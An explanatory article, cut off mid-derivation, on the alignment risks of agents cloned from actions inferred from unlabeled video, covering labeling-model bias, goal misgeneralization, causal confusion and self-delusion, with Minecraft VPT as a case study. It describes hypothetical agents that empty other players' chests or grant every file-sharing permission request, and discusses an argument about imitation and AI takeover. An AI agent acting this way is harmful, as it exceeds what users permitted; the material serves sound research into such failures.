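# Alignment risks of agents trained on actions inferred from unlabeled human video

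## How an agent learns to act from video that records no actions

An AI agent is a program that acts, for example by pressing keys in a game, moving a robot's arm or clicking through a website. One way to train an agent is to have it imitate people. The internet holds an enormous amount of video of people playing, working and using computers, but hardly any of it comes with a record of the keys, clicks or forces involved, which the agent needs in order to learn what to do when. Developers therefore train one model to infer the missing actions and a second, the agent, to imitate them. This means the agent learns from guesses about what people did. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, so it matters what kinds of errors those guesses contain.

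A few seconds of video from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with blocks, might show the view turning toward a wooden chest, the lid opening, and a grid of storage slots covering the screen. The player did this by moving a mouse and pressing its right button, which in Minecraft either uses the block in view or places the item in hand. The video doesn't record those mouse actions. OpenAI, announcing a system it had trained on such clips, wrote that online videos record what happened "but not precisely how it was achieved". The video also doesn't show whether the player opened the chest to put something away, take something out, or just check what was inside.

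### Cloning, and what to do when the actions are missing

The imitation step has a standard form, behavioral cloning. A developer trains a policy (the model that chooses the agent's next action from what it has observed so far) to predict the action that the demonstrator, the person in the video, took in each situation. Write $o_t$ for the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make this sum as small as possible:

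$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The penalty is large wherever the policy gave a low probability to what the person did. The formula measures only how well the policy matches the person's actions, with no term for reward or success. The method is simple and often works well, but *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting policies very fragile. One wrong action can put the agent in a situation that no demonstrator was in, where the policy has no examples to follow and drifts further from the demonstrated behavior.

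Without the actions $a_t$ there is nothing to sum. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the research behind OpenAI's announcement, filled the gap in three steps:

1. Record a small set of reference data. People do the activity while software logs every key press and mouse movement alongside the frames.
2. Train a labeling model on the reference data. It takes in a stretch of video and outputs the action at each moment. Usually this is an inverse dynamics model. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and an action; an inverse dynamics model works backward, from the states before and after to the action between them.
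3. Run the labeling model over a large body of ordinary video, treat its outputs as if a device had logged them, and clone the result. These outputs are the inferred actions, or pseudo-labels.

Baker and colleagues used about 2,000 hours of recorded play to label some 70,000 hours of online video.

The recipe makes sense only if inferring an action is easier than choosing one. It usually is, because the labeling model works on a finished recording and can estimate $a_t$ from all the frames $o_1, \dots, o_T$, including those after the action. The policy has to act live, so it has only the frames up to that moment. In the chest clip, the frame after the click shows the lid rising, which is nearly enough for a model that has learned what the right button does to infer the click. The policy sees only a player facing a chest and has to predict whether the player is about to open it, walk past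 it or break it up, which depends on what the player wants.

Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, worked out this advantage on mazes. Suppose an expert walks through a maze and never bumps into a wall. To label a step, subtract the position before it from the position after it: a difference of $(1, 0)$ means "right", $(-1, 0)$ means "left", and so on. A linear classifier, about the simplest model there is, can do that for a maze of any size. A policy for the same maze has to store the route. Chance matters too. On an open grid, a walker going from the top left corner to the bottom right can equally well step right or down, so even a perfect policy faces a coin flip at most squares. The labeling model sees where the walker ended up and faces none. In general

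$$H(a \mid s, s') \le H(a \mid s),$$

which means that uncertainty about the action $a$, given the current state $s$, never goes up on average when one also learns the next state $s'$. A small stock of recorded actions therefore tends to go further in training a labeling model than in training a policy directly.

Two variants will come up repeatedly. Latent-action methods, such as *ELA* (2026), learn a code for the change between two frames, then use a smaller set of recordings that do include actions to translate that code into real commands. For robots, developers convert human body movements into commands for a machine with different joints. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) surveys this and other approaches to learning without action labels.

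### From agents that relabel to a fixed labeling model

Imitation without recorded actions predates the current interest in video. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, trace it to work around 2002 in which robots copied human arm movements recorded by sensors on the demonstrator's body. Raw video became a realistic source once image recognition improved. In 2017, Nair and colleagues let a robot experiment, trained an inverse dynamics model on the results, and used the model to infer the actions in a single video so the robot could reproduce them. The term "imitation from observation" dates from the same year.

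A year later, *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) combined labeling with cloning, so that an agent could learn a general policy from several demonstrations instead of replaying one. The agent first acted at random and logged what happened. It trained a labeling model on this log, used the model to infer the actions in the demonstrations, and cloned them. The basic version, BCO(0), stopped there. In BCO(α), the agent then tried out its new policy, added the experience to its log, retrained the labeling model, relabeled the demonstrations and cloned again, repeating these steps until it stopped improving. The number α sets how much new experience the agent collects in each round, relative to the first random phase.

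On four simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making an ant-like body run, the method came close to methods that had access to the demonstrators' actions, though it did worse at getting a car to a target on a hill. Two of those other methods needed at least 40 times as many steps in the environment to match BCO(0). The conditions were favorable because the demonstrators were trained agents with the same bodies and controls as the imitator, and the imitator learned from the simulator's state readings instead of video frames. The experiments show that the loop works, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work with footage of people.

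Baker and colleagues dropped the 2018 loop because a labeling model retrained in this way gets better only at sequences the agent can already perform. For example, if the agent never finds a chest, it can't supply an example of opening one. Paid players reach most of the relevant parts of the game in normal play, so the 2022 system trained its labeling model once, on their recordings, and held it fixed while the policy learned. The drawback is that if the fixed labeling model misreads something the paid players never did, nothing later in training corrects it. In the 2018 loop, the agent could at least try the wrong action, see a different result and learn from that.

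Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) return to the loop in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Their system uses a video generator to propose what should happen next, infers the action that would bring it about, executes that action with some random noise, and retrains on what actually happened. Their agent obtained an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps, with no rewards and no recorded expert actions. They also describe ASH, another 2026 system, which trains its labeling model on the agent's own play and then labels internet footage of games such as Pokémon and Zelda. Both designs are in use, and they can fail in different ways.

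### Three ways to misread a demonstrator

An **action error** is an inferred action that differs from what the demonstrator did. The labeling model might infer a press of the left button, which attacks, when the player pressed the right button, or it might place the press several frames late. Recording the real actions would avoid these errors.

A **goal error** occurs when someone attributes to the demonstrator, or the agent learns, a purpose that the demonstrator did not have. Suppose that every button press in the chest clip is labeled correctly. The player was putting stone away in their own chest, but the agent learns to open any chest it sees and empty it. The two behaviors involve the same key presses until the lid opens. This ambiguity has long been known in the branch of imitation learning that tries to recover the demonstrator's reward function, a numerical statement of what counts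 as success. Burnwal and colleagues note that many reward functions can explain the same optimal behavior. Behavioral cloning does not specify a goal explicitly, but a cloned policy can still behave as if it had one, and in an unfamiliar situation that goal may turn out to be wrong. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the agent pursues the unintended goal competently.

Doing nothing is easy to label correctly, but the label doesn't record the reason for it. Baker and colleagues found that null actions, moments with no key press or mouse movement, made up 35% of their players' actions. Players were waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions, or away fetching a glass of water. "Nothing" is the right label in every case, so a clone trained on those labels learns to stand still without learning why the players did.

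The remaining problem is **missing information**, when the demonstrator knew something that the frames do not show. A player may remember what they stored in a chest an hour ago, or hear a monster behind a wall. Sometimes the developer discards the information. Baker and colleagues shrank each frame from 640 by 360 pixels to 128 by 128 to save computation, so their models received a coarser picture than the players saw.

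Morin and colleagues measured this unusually cleanly, again in a maze, with a destination that changed from run to run. A labeling model that was never told the destination still inferred every action perfectly, because the step from one square to the next reveals the action. A policy that was never told the destination could not reach perfect accuracy, even after training on every possible step with the true actions supplied. One could call this a goal error, since the policy lacks the goal, but it can be fixed by supplying the missing information. Once told the destination, the policy reached perfect accuracy with enough data. That remedy may not work for an agent that has learned to empty other people's chests, because it may already have seen everything the demonstrator saw.

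An agent can also learn bad behavior from correct action labels. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game, using recorded controller inputs rather than inferred labels. They point out that such an agent will inevitably pick up the habits of novice and malicious players too. In their test case, players could leave the starting area by any of three launch pads. The researchers wanted the agent to use only one, but it used all three in proportions similar to those of human players. They fixed this with selected demonstrations and then feedback on the agent's behavior. Better labels would not have helped, because the agent was already imitating the players accurately.

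Cloning does not favor careful demonstrators either. If the player in a video robs a neighbor's chest, an agent that learns to rob chests has imitated the player correctly. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks? (2026)* reports experiments in which agents learned to imitate a teacher that ignored safety about as easily as a safe one on the tasks they trained on. On new tasks, the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate.

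### A copy of the labels

The distinction matters for alignment because a developer may believe that the agent copies what people did, when it copies a model's guess at what they did. Morin and colleagues make this exact. Given unlimited video and a flexible enough policy, cloning inferred actions converges to

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \int \hat{h}(a \mid s, s')\, v^*(s' \mid s)\, ds'$$

Here $v^*$ describes how situations actually unfold when the demonstrator is acting, and $\hat{h}$ is the labeling model. The clone learns from people how situations unfold, but it gets its actions from the labeling model. More video improves the estimate of $v^*$ but does not improve $\hat{h}$.

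Morin and colleagues also prove that, in this limit, the clone's average divergence from the demonstrator is no larger than the labeling model's average divergence from the true inverse dynamics, which are the correct probabilities of each action given the states before and after. A good labeling model therefore guarantees a good clone, on average and in the situations that demonstrators get into. But the average divergence can be small even if the model mislabels a rare action every time, and that action may be an important one, such as the click that deletes a file. The analysis also assumes that the video and the reference data come from the same expert. They list this as a limitation, and a collection of internet video will not normally satisfy it.

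Some arguments that imitation is safe depend on training the agent to match what humans actually do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not take control of humanity and let it die out. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept that outcome, so a system that did this would be imitating humans very badly. Their argument assumes that training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from humans. Inferring actions doesn't refute the argument, but the agent then learns to match the labeling model's account of humans, so the argument needs an extra premise about how accurate that account is.

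The same gap affects ordinary testing. A developer who checks the policy against inferred actions from videos held back from training measures how closely the policy agrees with the labeling model. If that model consistently mislabels an action in the same way, a policy that has learned the error will score well.

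## What video frames leave undecided about a person's actions

Whether a labeling model makes that kind of consistent mistake depends largely on how much the frames show. When a chest lid rises, the player almost certainly pressed the right mouse button. But many actions leave no visible trace, or the same trace as another action. In those cases, the model can at best guess what people in the reference data usually do in that situation, and the people in the videos may have other habits.

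### Bayes' rule for a labeling model

Take one step of a video. Let $s$ be the situation before it, $s'$ the situation after it and $a$ the action in between. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for how often people choose $a$ in situation $s$, which is a fact about their habits. Write $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for how often $a$ turns $s$ into $s'$, which is a fact about the game, the computer or the physical world. The chance that a person takes action $a$ and ends up in $s'$ is the product of the two. Dividing by the total chance of ending up in $s'$, by whatever action $b$, gives the output of an ideal labeling model:

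$$h(a \mid s, s') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, b)}$$

If only one action could have produced the change, every other term in the sum is zero, $\pi$ cancels, and the label is the same whoever was acting. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) use the same formula in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* and note this special case, but they expect most real tasks to fall outside it. For example, a robot hand with more joints than it needs can make the same change of pose with countless combinations of forces.

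If two actions are equally likely to produce the change, $p$ cancels instead, and only the habits remain. The frames then contribute nothing to the choice between those two actions. (Methods that learn action codes without any recorded actions face an ambiguity of their own.)

In practice, labeling models usually use more than two frames, which reduces the ambiguity. $s'$ can then stand for everything later in the clip, so a consequence that appears a minute after the action still counts as evidence. But an action whose effects never appear on screen stays ambiguous however long the clip is.

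### A dialog that closes the same way twice

Suppose a program opens a dialog asking for permission to share the user's files. Enter accepts, Escape dismisses, and the dialog closes identically either way. People in the reference data accept 90% of the time; perhaps they are paid testers who want to get on with the task. The people who made the videos accept 20% of the time. Both keys are certain to close the dialog, so $p = 1$ for each, and the ideal labeling model for the reference data gives

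$$h(\text{accept} \mid s, s') = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.9$$

The same calculation gives 0.2 for the people in the videos. A bigger network or more reference data would not move the 0.9 closer to 0.2, because 0.9 is the correct answer for the reference data.

A developer can turn this probability into labels by always taking the likelier action. Every case is then labeled "accept", which is right 90% of the time on held-out reference data and 20% of the time on the videos, and a policy cloned from these labels always accepts. The developer can also sample each label from the probability, as in the training formula of Baker and colleagues. A random 90% of cases are then labeled "accept", and the cloned policy accepts 90% of the time.

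| How the labels come about | Correct on reference data | Correct on videos | Clone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier action, "accept" | 90% | 20% | 100% |
| Sampled, 90% "accept" | 82% | 26% | 90% |
| Sampled, 20% "accept" (the video makers' habits) | 26% | 68% | 20% |

In the last row, a labeling model fitted to the video makers gets about a third of the individual labels wrong, but the clone still accepts exactly as often as the video makers do because the errors balance out. This labeling model scores by far the worst of the three on held-out reference data, so a developer who chose by that score would reject the only one that produces the right policy.

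Weak visual evidence may not help. Suppose the window flickers in a way that is five times as likely after a dismissal as after an acceptance. With the reference habits, the flicker lowers the odds of "accept" from 9:1 to 9:5, so "accept" is still the likelier label, at 64%. With the video makers' habits, it lowers the odds from 1:4 to 1:20, which puts the probability of "accept" below 5%. Someone who knew both sets of habits could correct for the difference by reweighting the probabilities, but the recordings that would have shown the video makers' habits are missing.

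These numbers are invented, but the mechanism appears in published work. Morin and colleagues tested a maze in which the walker sometimes stays put whatever it tries. They note that when the position does not change, the ideal labeling model can only reproduce the expert's own policy. Baker and colleagues note that their paid players may have played differently from the people who posted videos.

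Letting the agent gather its own reference data, as Torabi and colleagues did, does not solve the problem, because the habits in the formula are then the agent's own. Yang and colleagues object that the labeling model then depends on the current policy, and that the agent cannot get the best labeling model until it has learned the best policy. In the dialog example, an agent that starts by pressing keys at random accepts half the time. Its labeling model assigns "accept" to half the videos, so the clone also accepts half the time, and the next round starts with the same policy. The agent cannot learn from trying the wrong action, because it looks the same as the right one.

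### What accurate labels guarantee

The inequality of Morin and colleagues, which bounds the clone's error by the labeling model's, shows what goes wrong in the dialog example. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

This is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and grows when $Q$ gives little probability to things that happen often under $P$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is

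$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\, \mathrm{KL}(h^* \,\|\, \hat h)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy of the expert in the videos, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy cloned from inferred actions, given unlimited video and a flexible enough network. On the right, $\hat h$ is the developer's labeling model, and $h^*$ is the ideal labeling model for that expert, obtained by using $\pi^*$ as the habits in Bayes' rule for $h$. The averages $\mathbb{E}$ are over the situations $s$ that the expert encounters and, on the right, also over the situations $s'$ that follow.

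The proof takes a few lines. Let $v^*(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that $s'$ follows $s$ when the expert is acting. Multiply the top and bottom of the fraction inside the right-hand logarithm by $v^*$, which changes nothing. The top, $h^* v^*$, is now the true joint probability of the action and the next situation. The bottom, $\hat h v^*$, is the joint probability that the labeling model implies. A divergence between joint distributions always splits into two parts:

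$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\, \mathrm{KL}(h^* \,\|\, \hat h) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s' \mid s, a) \,\|\, \hat p(s' \mid s, a)\big)$$

The last term measures the divergence between the true consequences of each action and the consequences that the labels imply, $\hat p$. A divergence is never negative, so dropping this term gives the inequality.

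The dropped term can be large. For example, if a walker on an open grid steps right or down with equal probability, and a labeling model swaps the two labels, then every label is wrong and the right-hand side is infinite. The clone still steps right half the time and down half the time, as the walker does.

In the dialog example nothing is lost, because the dialog closes the same way after either action and the last term is zero. With sampled labels, both sides equal

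$$0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 1.36 \text{ nats}$$

On a geometric average, the clone assigns the person's actual choice about a quarter of the probability it should. If every label is "accept", the clone assigns zero probability to dismissing, and both sides are infinite.

The inequality holds regardless of who supplied the reference recordings, but whether its right-hand side shrinks depends on who they were. If the same people appear in the recordings and the videos, adding recordings moves $\hat h$ toward $h^*$, so the right-hand side goes to zero and the clone converges on the expert. If the two groups differ, adding recordings moves $\hat h$ toward the ideal labeling model for the wrong group, and the clone is no longer guaranteed to converge on the expert. In the dialog example, the bound stays at 1.36 nats however many recordings are added.

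### Why labeling needs fewer recorded actions than cloning

The inequality is a theorem, but the practical case for inferring actions also depends on a second claim, which Morin and colleagues support with arguments and experiments rather than a general proof. They claim that a labeling model usually gets closer to its ideal than a directly cloned policy gets to the expert when both are trained on the same recorded actions. Given both the inequality and this claim, cloning the inferred actions should work better than cloning the few recorded ones. In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues found the labeling model about a hundred times as data-efficient as a cloned policy.

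The labeling model needs fewer examples even though it takes in twice as much, the situation after the action as well as the one before. Morin and colleagues' first explanation is that the rule it has to learn is often simpler, as with the maze that needs only a subtraction. A simple rule fits in a small model, and small models need fewer examples. But in their mazes the labeling model kept its advantage even when both models were the same large network. They attribute this to the tendency of neural networks to settle on a simple rule when many rules fit the data.

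Their other explanation is that an action is usually less random once its result is known. In linear regression, the uncertainty of the fitted line grows in proportion to the variance of the noise, and they expect something similar here. They tested this on the open grid. With few recorded actions, the performance of direct cloning got worse as the expert chose more randomly between right and down, while that of cloning from inferred actions declined much less.

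In reported experiments on Procgen, a set of 16 small arcade-style games, labeling beat direct cloning by "a few orders of magnitude" in nine games, with modest gains or none in the other seven. The average advantage was larger in games where the character moves only when the player moves it than in games with momentum, gravity or moving platforms. Part of this advantage comes from extra data, since labeling also used 2.6 million steps without recorded actions and direct cloning did not.

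Their two robotics tests are fairer in that respect, because every method first trained on the unlabeled video. In Push-T, a simulated tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten longer tasks for a simulated robot arm. When about 5% of the demonstrations had recorded actions, policies based on a labeling model beat direct cloning in most comparisons. The margin was especially wide on Push-T, where the action is the tool's position, which is visible in the frames.

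All of this favors labeling when the frames nearly determine the action. In the maze where the walker may stay put, a simple labeling model still did very well as long as the walker moved some of the time. When the walker never moved, labeling became the same problem as cloning and lost its advantage. The dialog resembles this second case, but it is a small part of a task that may otherwise be easy to label, so errors there would barely lower the labeling model's average accuracy.

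### Errors that average out and errors that do not

If the errors in inferred mouse movements are random and don't lean left or right overall, a policy that sees thousands of similar moments learns the average movement, which is correct. The noise only means that it needs more video. With button presses, random errors can persist in the policy's behavior. If a person always accepts a dialog but a random 10% of those presses are wrongly inferred as "dismiss", the policy learns to accept 90% of the time. It matches the person exactly if it always chooses its most likely action, but if it samples its actions, it keeps dismissing one dialog in ten, however much video it trains on.

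In the dialog example, the errors are biased in one direction, so more video makes the clone's estimate of the acceptance rate more precise without correcting it. With 100 clips, the estimate would typically be within about 3 percentage points of the wrong value, 90%. With a million clips, it would be within about 0.03 points. Comparing separately trained clones would not reveal the error either, because they would all agree.

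Baker and colleagues found that their agents crafted more items as the reference data grew to about 100 hours, with little or no gain after that. The remaining label errors may not matter for crafting, or they may be errors that more play from the same people cannot remove. The crafting rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Training a model on its own output can further entrench an error. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 DeepMind report by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, points out that if a language model's own text ends up in the corpus, retraining on it only confirms the model's biases. The same would happen here if a developer let the clone use the computer, logged its key presses and added them to the reference data. The log would be accurate, but the actions in it would come from an agent that accepts 90% of the time.

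### The brake light

Recording what the people in the videos did would remove every error described so far, but it would not remove causal confusion, the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies a person's action as the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two policies trained to imitate a human driver. Both see the road through the windshield, but one also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so this policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only after it brakes. The policy that can't see the dashboard drives well.

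De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of agents on simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the agents with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but scored worse when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that did not, but drove only a little over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. All of these experiments used recorded actions, so even with perfect labels, low error on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence of good driving.

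One remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of causes of the expert's actions, then find the right one by asking an expert or seeing which policy earns the most reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most common case, in which the policy repeats its previous action, and presents a method that needs no access to the environment during training.

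Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute this diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They argue that the policy in these experiments can see everything that matters, so nothing hidden is confusing it. They attribute the failures to the familiar drift of cloned policies, made worse because each mistake feeds into the policy's later inputs. If a clone errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, its total error over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$. If an expert corrects the clone in the situations it gets into, as in the DAgger procedure, the error grows only as $T\varepsilon$. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, $T\varepsilon$ is about one mistake, while $T^2\varepsilon$ is 1,000, or one mistake per step, which is no useful guarantee.

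The disagreement affects what a developer should do. If Spencer and colleagues are right, enough varied data and a flexible enough model will fix the problem, and a simulator can often replace the expert. They concede that this does not hold when a cause of the person's actions is truly hidden.

Newer evidence partly supports them. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) built a toy version of the brake-light problem. The light lags one step behind the obstacle, but the obstacle stays in view for several steps, so the two usually appear together. The moments when an obstacle appears or disappears are enough to tell them apart, and deeper networks learned the right rule faster. They then trained game-playing policies of up to 1.2 billion parameters on thousands of hours of recorded play. To test how much a policy relied on the screen, they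 swapped in frames from other scenes, kept the past actions the same and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger models trained on more data generally relied more on the screen. This is encouraging evidence that they depend less on copying past actions, but it doesn't show that they use the right information on the screen, where misleading cues like the brake light also appear.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent robot policies that rely on distracting objects or camera angles. It reports that each case has needed its own fix or costly expert help, and concludes that no fix has been shown to work in another case.

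Inferred actions can make the brake-light problem worse. Suppose the labeling model places every action one step late. The light in the toy problem also shows the previous step's action, so it now matches the labels perfectly, while the obstacle does not. When the light and the obstacle disagree, the labels now support the wrong rule, which is to brake when the light is on. More video only strengthens that rule, whereas more recordings with correctly timed actions might have helped.

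### What only the demonstrator knew

*Shaking the foundations* examines the case that Spencer and colleagues set aside, in which a cause is hidden from the policy. Ortega and colleagues start with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model trained on many such episodes, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the expert always finds a prize. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as if an informed expert had made it.

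In symbols, let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. Watching an expert open box $a$ reveals everything, so $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$. Opening a box without knowing where the prize is reveals nothing until one looks inside:

$$P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the agent itself has chosen, so that the action carries no information about what the expert knew.

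The error can grow over many steps. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is an ordinary machine as if it is the best, but an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. An imitator that counts its own choice as evidence therefore doubles the odds it gives machine 3 of being the best, relative to any one of the others, even though it lost. In one of their simulated runs, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times, while machine 1 was the best. When the imitator learned only from the payouts, it moved toward the best machine in all three runs.

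Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", and that in this setting neither more data nor a more expressive model removes the bias. Their solution is to let the agent act during training and have the expert say what they would have done in its place. They leave open the problem of how to learn from demonstrations alone. Their solution can't be applied to 70,000 hours of internet video, because nobody can ask the people who made the videos what they would have done.

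Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who slow down because ice is forecast. A car that imitates them without the forecast may treat its own speed as evidence that the road is clear. The researchers expect this delusion to be large when the expert's choices reveal much more about the hidden fact than the environment does, and small when the environment soon reveals it, as when the wheels begin to slip. They prove that demonstrations alone can suffice to avoid the delusion, but only if there are unlimited demonstrations of unlimited length, the hidden fact stays fixed throughout each one, and every action is tried repeatedly in every situation. In their practical method, the agent first explores to learn how the hidden fact affects the results of its actions, then uses this to infer what the expert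 knew. The method did better than ordinary cloning in their tests, but it cannot recover a fact that never affects anything the agent observes.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests an easier approach. An agent can learn the rules of a task from demonstrations, along with the delusion, and a short round of further training on its own interactions can then remove the delusion. This makes the problem less serious for developers who can run that training in a setting where mistakes are harmless.

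Labeling models often avoid these problems because they can infer an action from its result without information about the reason for it. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) compared inverse dynamics with behavioral cloning as pretraining for later imitation. Inverse dynamics did clearly better when the context behind the demonstrations was hidden, probably because hidden context misleads cloning. But a policy cloned from a labeling model's output still has to choose actions without that context, and even perfect labels don't determine the person's goal.

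Suppose now that every key press in the permission dialog example is recorded correctly, and that the people in the videos accept all requests from programs they trust and refuse all others. They trust one program in five, but nothing on the screen shows which. A clone accepts the first request 20% of the time, the same rate as the people, but regardless of the program. If it receives its own past actions as input, it then treats that "accept" as evidence that the user trusts the program, and in the videos such users accepted every later request. So in one out of five sessions with an untrusted program, the clone grants every permission requested.

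## Minecraft: labeling 70,000 hours of play

OpenAI's Video PreTraining, from 2022, was the first system to label internet video on this scale. Its results are dated because agents have advanced a great deal since, but Baker and colleagues documented nearly every step, including two surprises. Their early clones stood still almost all the time, and later the policy got worse at predicting recorded actions while the rest of training seemed to be going well.

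### Paid players and found videos

OpenAI paid freelancers $20 an hour to produce the reference data. The job advertisement did not ask for experience with Minecraft, and OpenAI picked the first ten players at random from the applicants. At first, OpenAI told them only to play as they normally would in survival mode, where players start with nothing. A modified copy of the game logged their key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. OpenAI trained the labeling model on 1,962 hours of these recordings, a mix of general play and sessions devoted to collecting wood.

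To collect unlabeled video, Baker and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They rejected videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned consoles, multiplayer or time-lapse, which left about 270,000 hours. Much of this was still unsuitable because it showed other game modes or had overlays such as logos or the player's face. Paid workers sorted 8,800 sample images into clean survival play, survival play with overlays, and everything else. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three frames per second of every video. They kept videos that were at least 80% clean and extracted the clean stretches of five seconds or more, which came to about 70,000 hours.

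This filter checks only how the frames look, so a clip with an editing cut in the middle can pass even though no key press caused the jump. The search terms also favor tutorials and first episodes, whose makers may play differently from freelancers hired without regard to experience. Any such difference biases the labels wherever the frames don't show which action was taken.

### Labels from 6.4 seconds of video

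The labeling model takes in 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds, and outputs an action for each. Frames near the end of this window have almost no later frames to provide context, so Baker and colleagues moved the window forward 64 frames at a time and kept only the labels for the middle 64. Except at the start and end of a video, each label draws on between 1.6 and 4.8 seconds of later footage. Effects that appear after that can't inform the label. For example, a Minecraft furnace takes ten seconds to smelt one item, so no window shows both the player loading the furnace and the iron coming out.

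The policy then trained on the standard cloning loss, with each action $a_t$ sampled from the labeling model's probabilities. The main policy had half a billion parameters, and its training made 30 passes over the 70,000 hours, which took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

The labeling model gives a separate probability for each of 20 keys and mouse buttons. This does no harm when the frames make every key clear, but when they don't, a sampled label can mix parts of two different actions. Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem for the policy. Suppose half the players in some situation move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A model that treats the keys separately gives each of the four a probability of 50%. Sampling from it produces 16 combinations equally often, and 14 of them, including pressing no key at all, are things that nobody did. The developers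 redesigned the policy to predict keys jointly, but the labeling model kept its separate outputs.

### What the 90.6% leaves out

On reference play held back from training, the labeling model reached 90.6% accuracy for key presses, which *GROOT* (2023), a later paper on Minecraft agents, incorrectly gives as over 95%. For mouse movements it had an $R^2$ of 0.97, meaning its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation. There are no such figures for the web videos because nobody recorded the actions in them. Baker and colleagues tried to prepare the labeling model for unfamiliar footage by randomly changing the color, brightness and angle of its training clips. This should help with visual differences but not with differences in how people play.

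The 90.6% also combines keys that players use at very different rates. *TaskFrame* (2026) counted key presses in a sample of the same freelancers' play. Players moved forward in 35.4% of frames and attacked in 20.9%, but used or placed something in only 3.5% and pressed a hotbar key, which changes the item in hand, in 0.3%. A labeling model that never reported a hotbar key would be right about those keys in 99.7% of frames.

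Baker and colleagues give no formula for their accuracy figure. It is unlikely to be a plain average over all keys and frames, because the result would then be poor. *TaskFrame* found no key pressed in 54.7% of frames. Even if players held down three of the 20 keys in all the remaining frames, a model that always predicted "not pressed" would score 93%. Presumably the figure gives more weight to actual presses, but it doesn't show how often the labeling model detects a particular action, such as dropping an item.

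In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) criticize this kind of single figure and report results key by key. Their labeling model, trained on about an hour of the first-person shooter *Cyberpunk 2077*, was 91.1% accurate over five keys. Its F1 score, which counts both missed presses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect model, was 0.79 for moving forward but only 0.54 for moving right and 0.47 for the space bar. OpenAI's labeling model had about 2,000 times as much training data and may well have done better on rare keys, but an overall accuracy of about 91% is not evidence that it did.

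### Clones that stood still

Null actions made up 35% of what the freelancers did, but early clones often did nothing more than 95% of the time. A small error in predicting when a pause ends can have this effect. Suppose that an active player stops with probability $q$ per frame and a motionless player starts again with probability $r$. In the long run, the share of frames spent doing nothing is

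$$\frac{q}{q + r}$$

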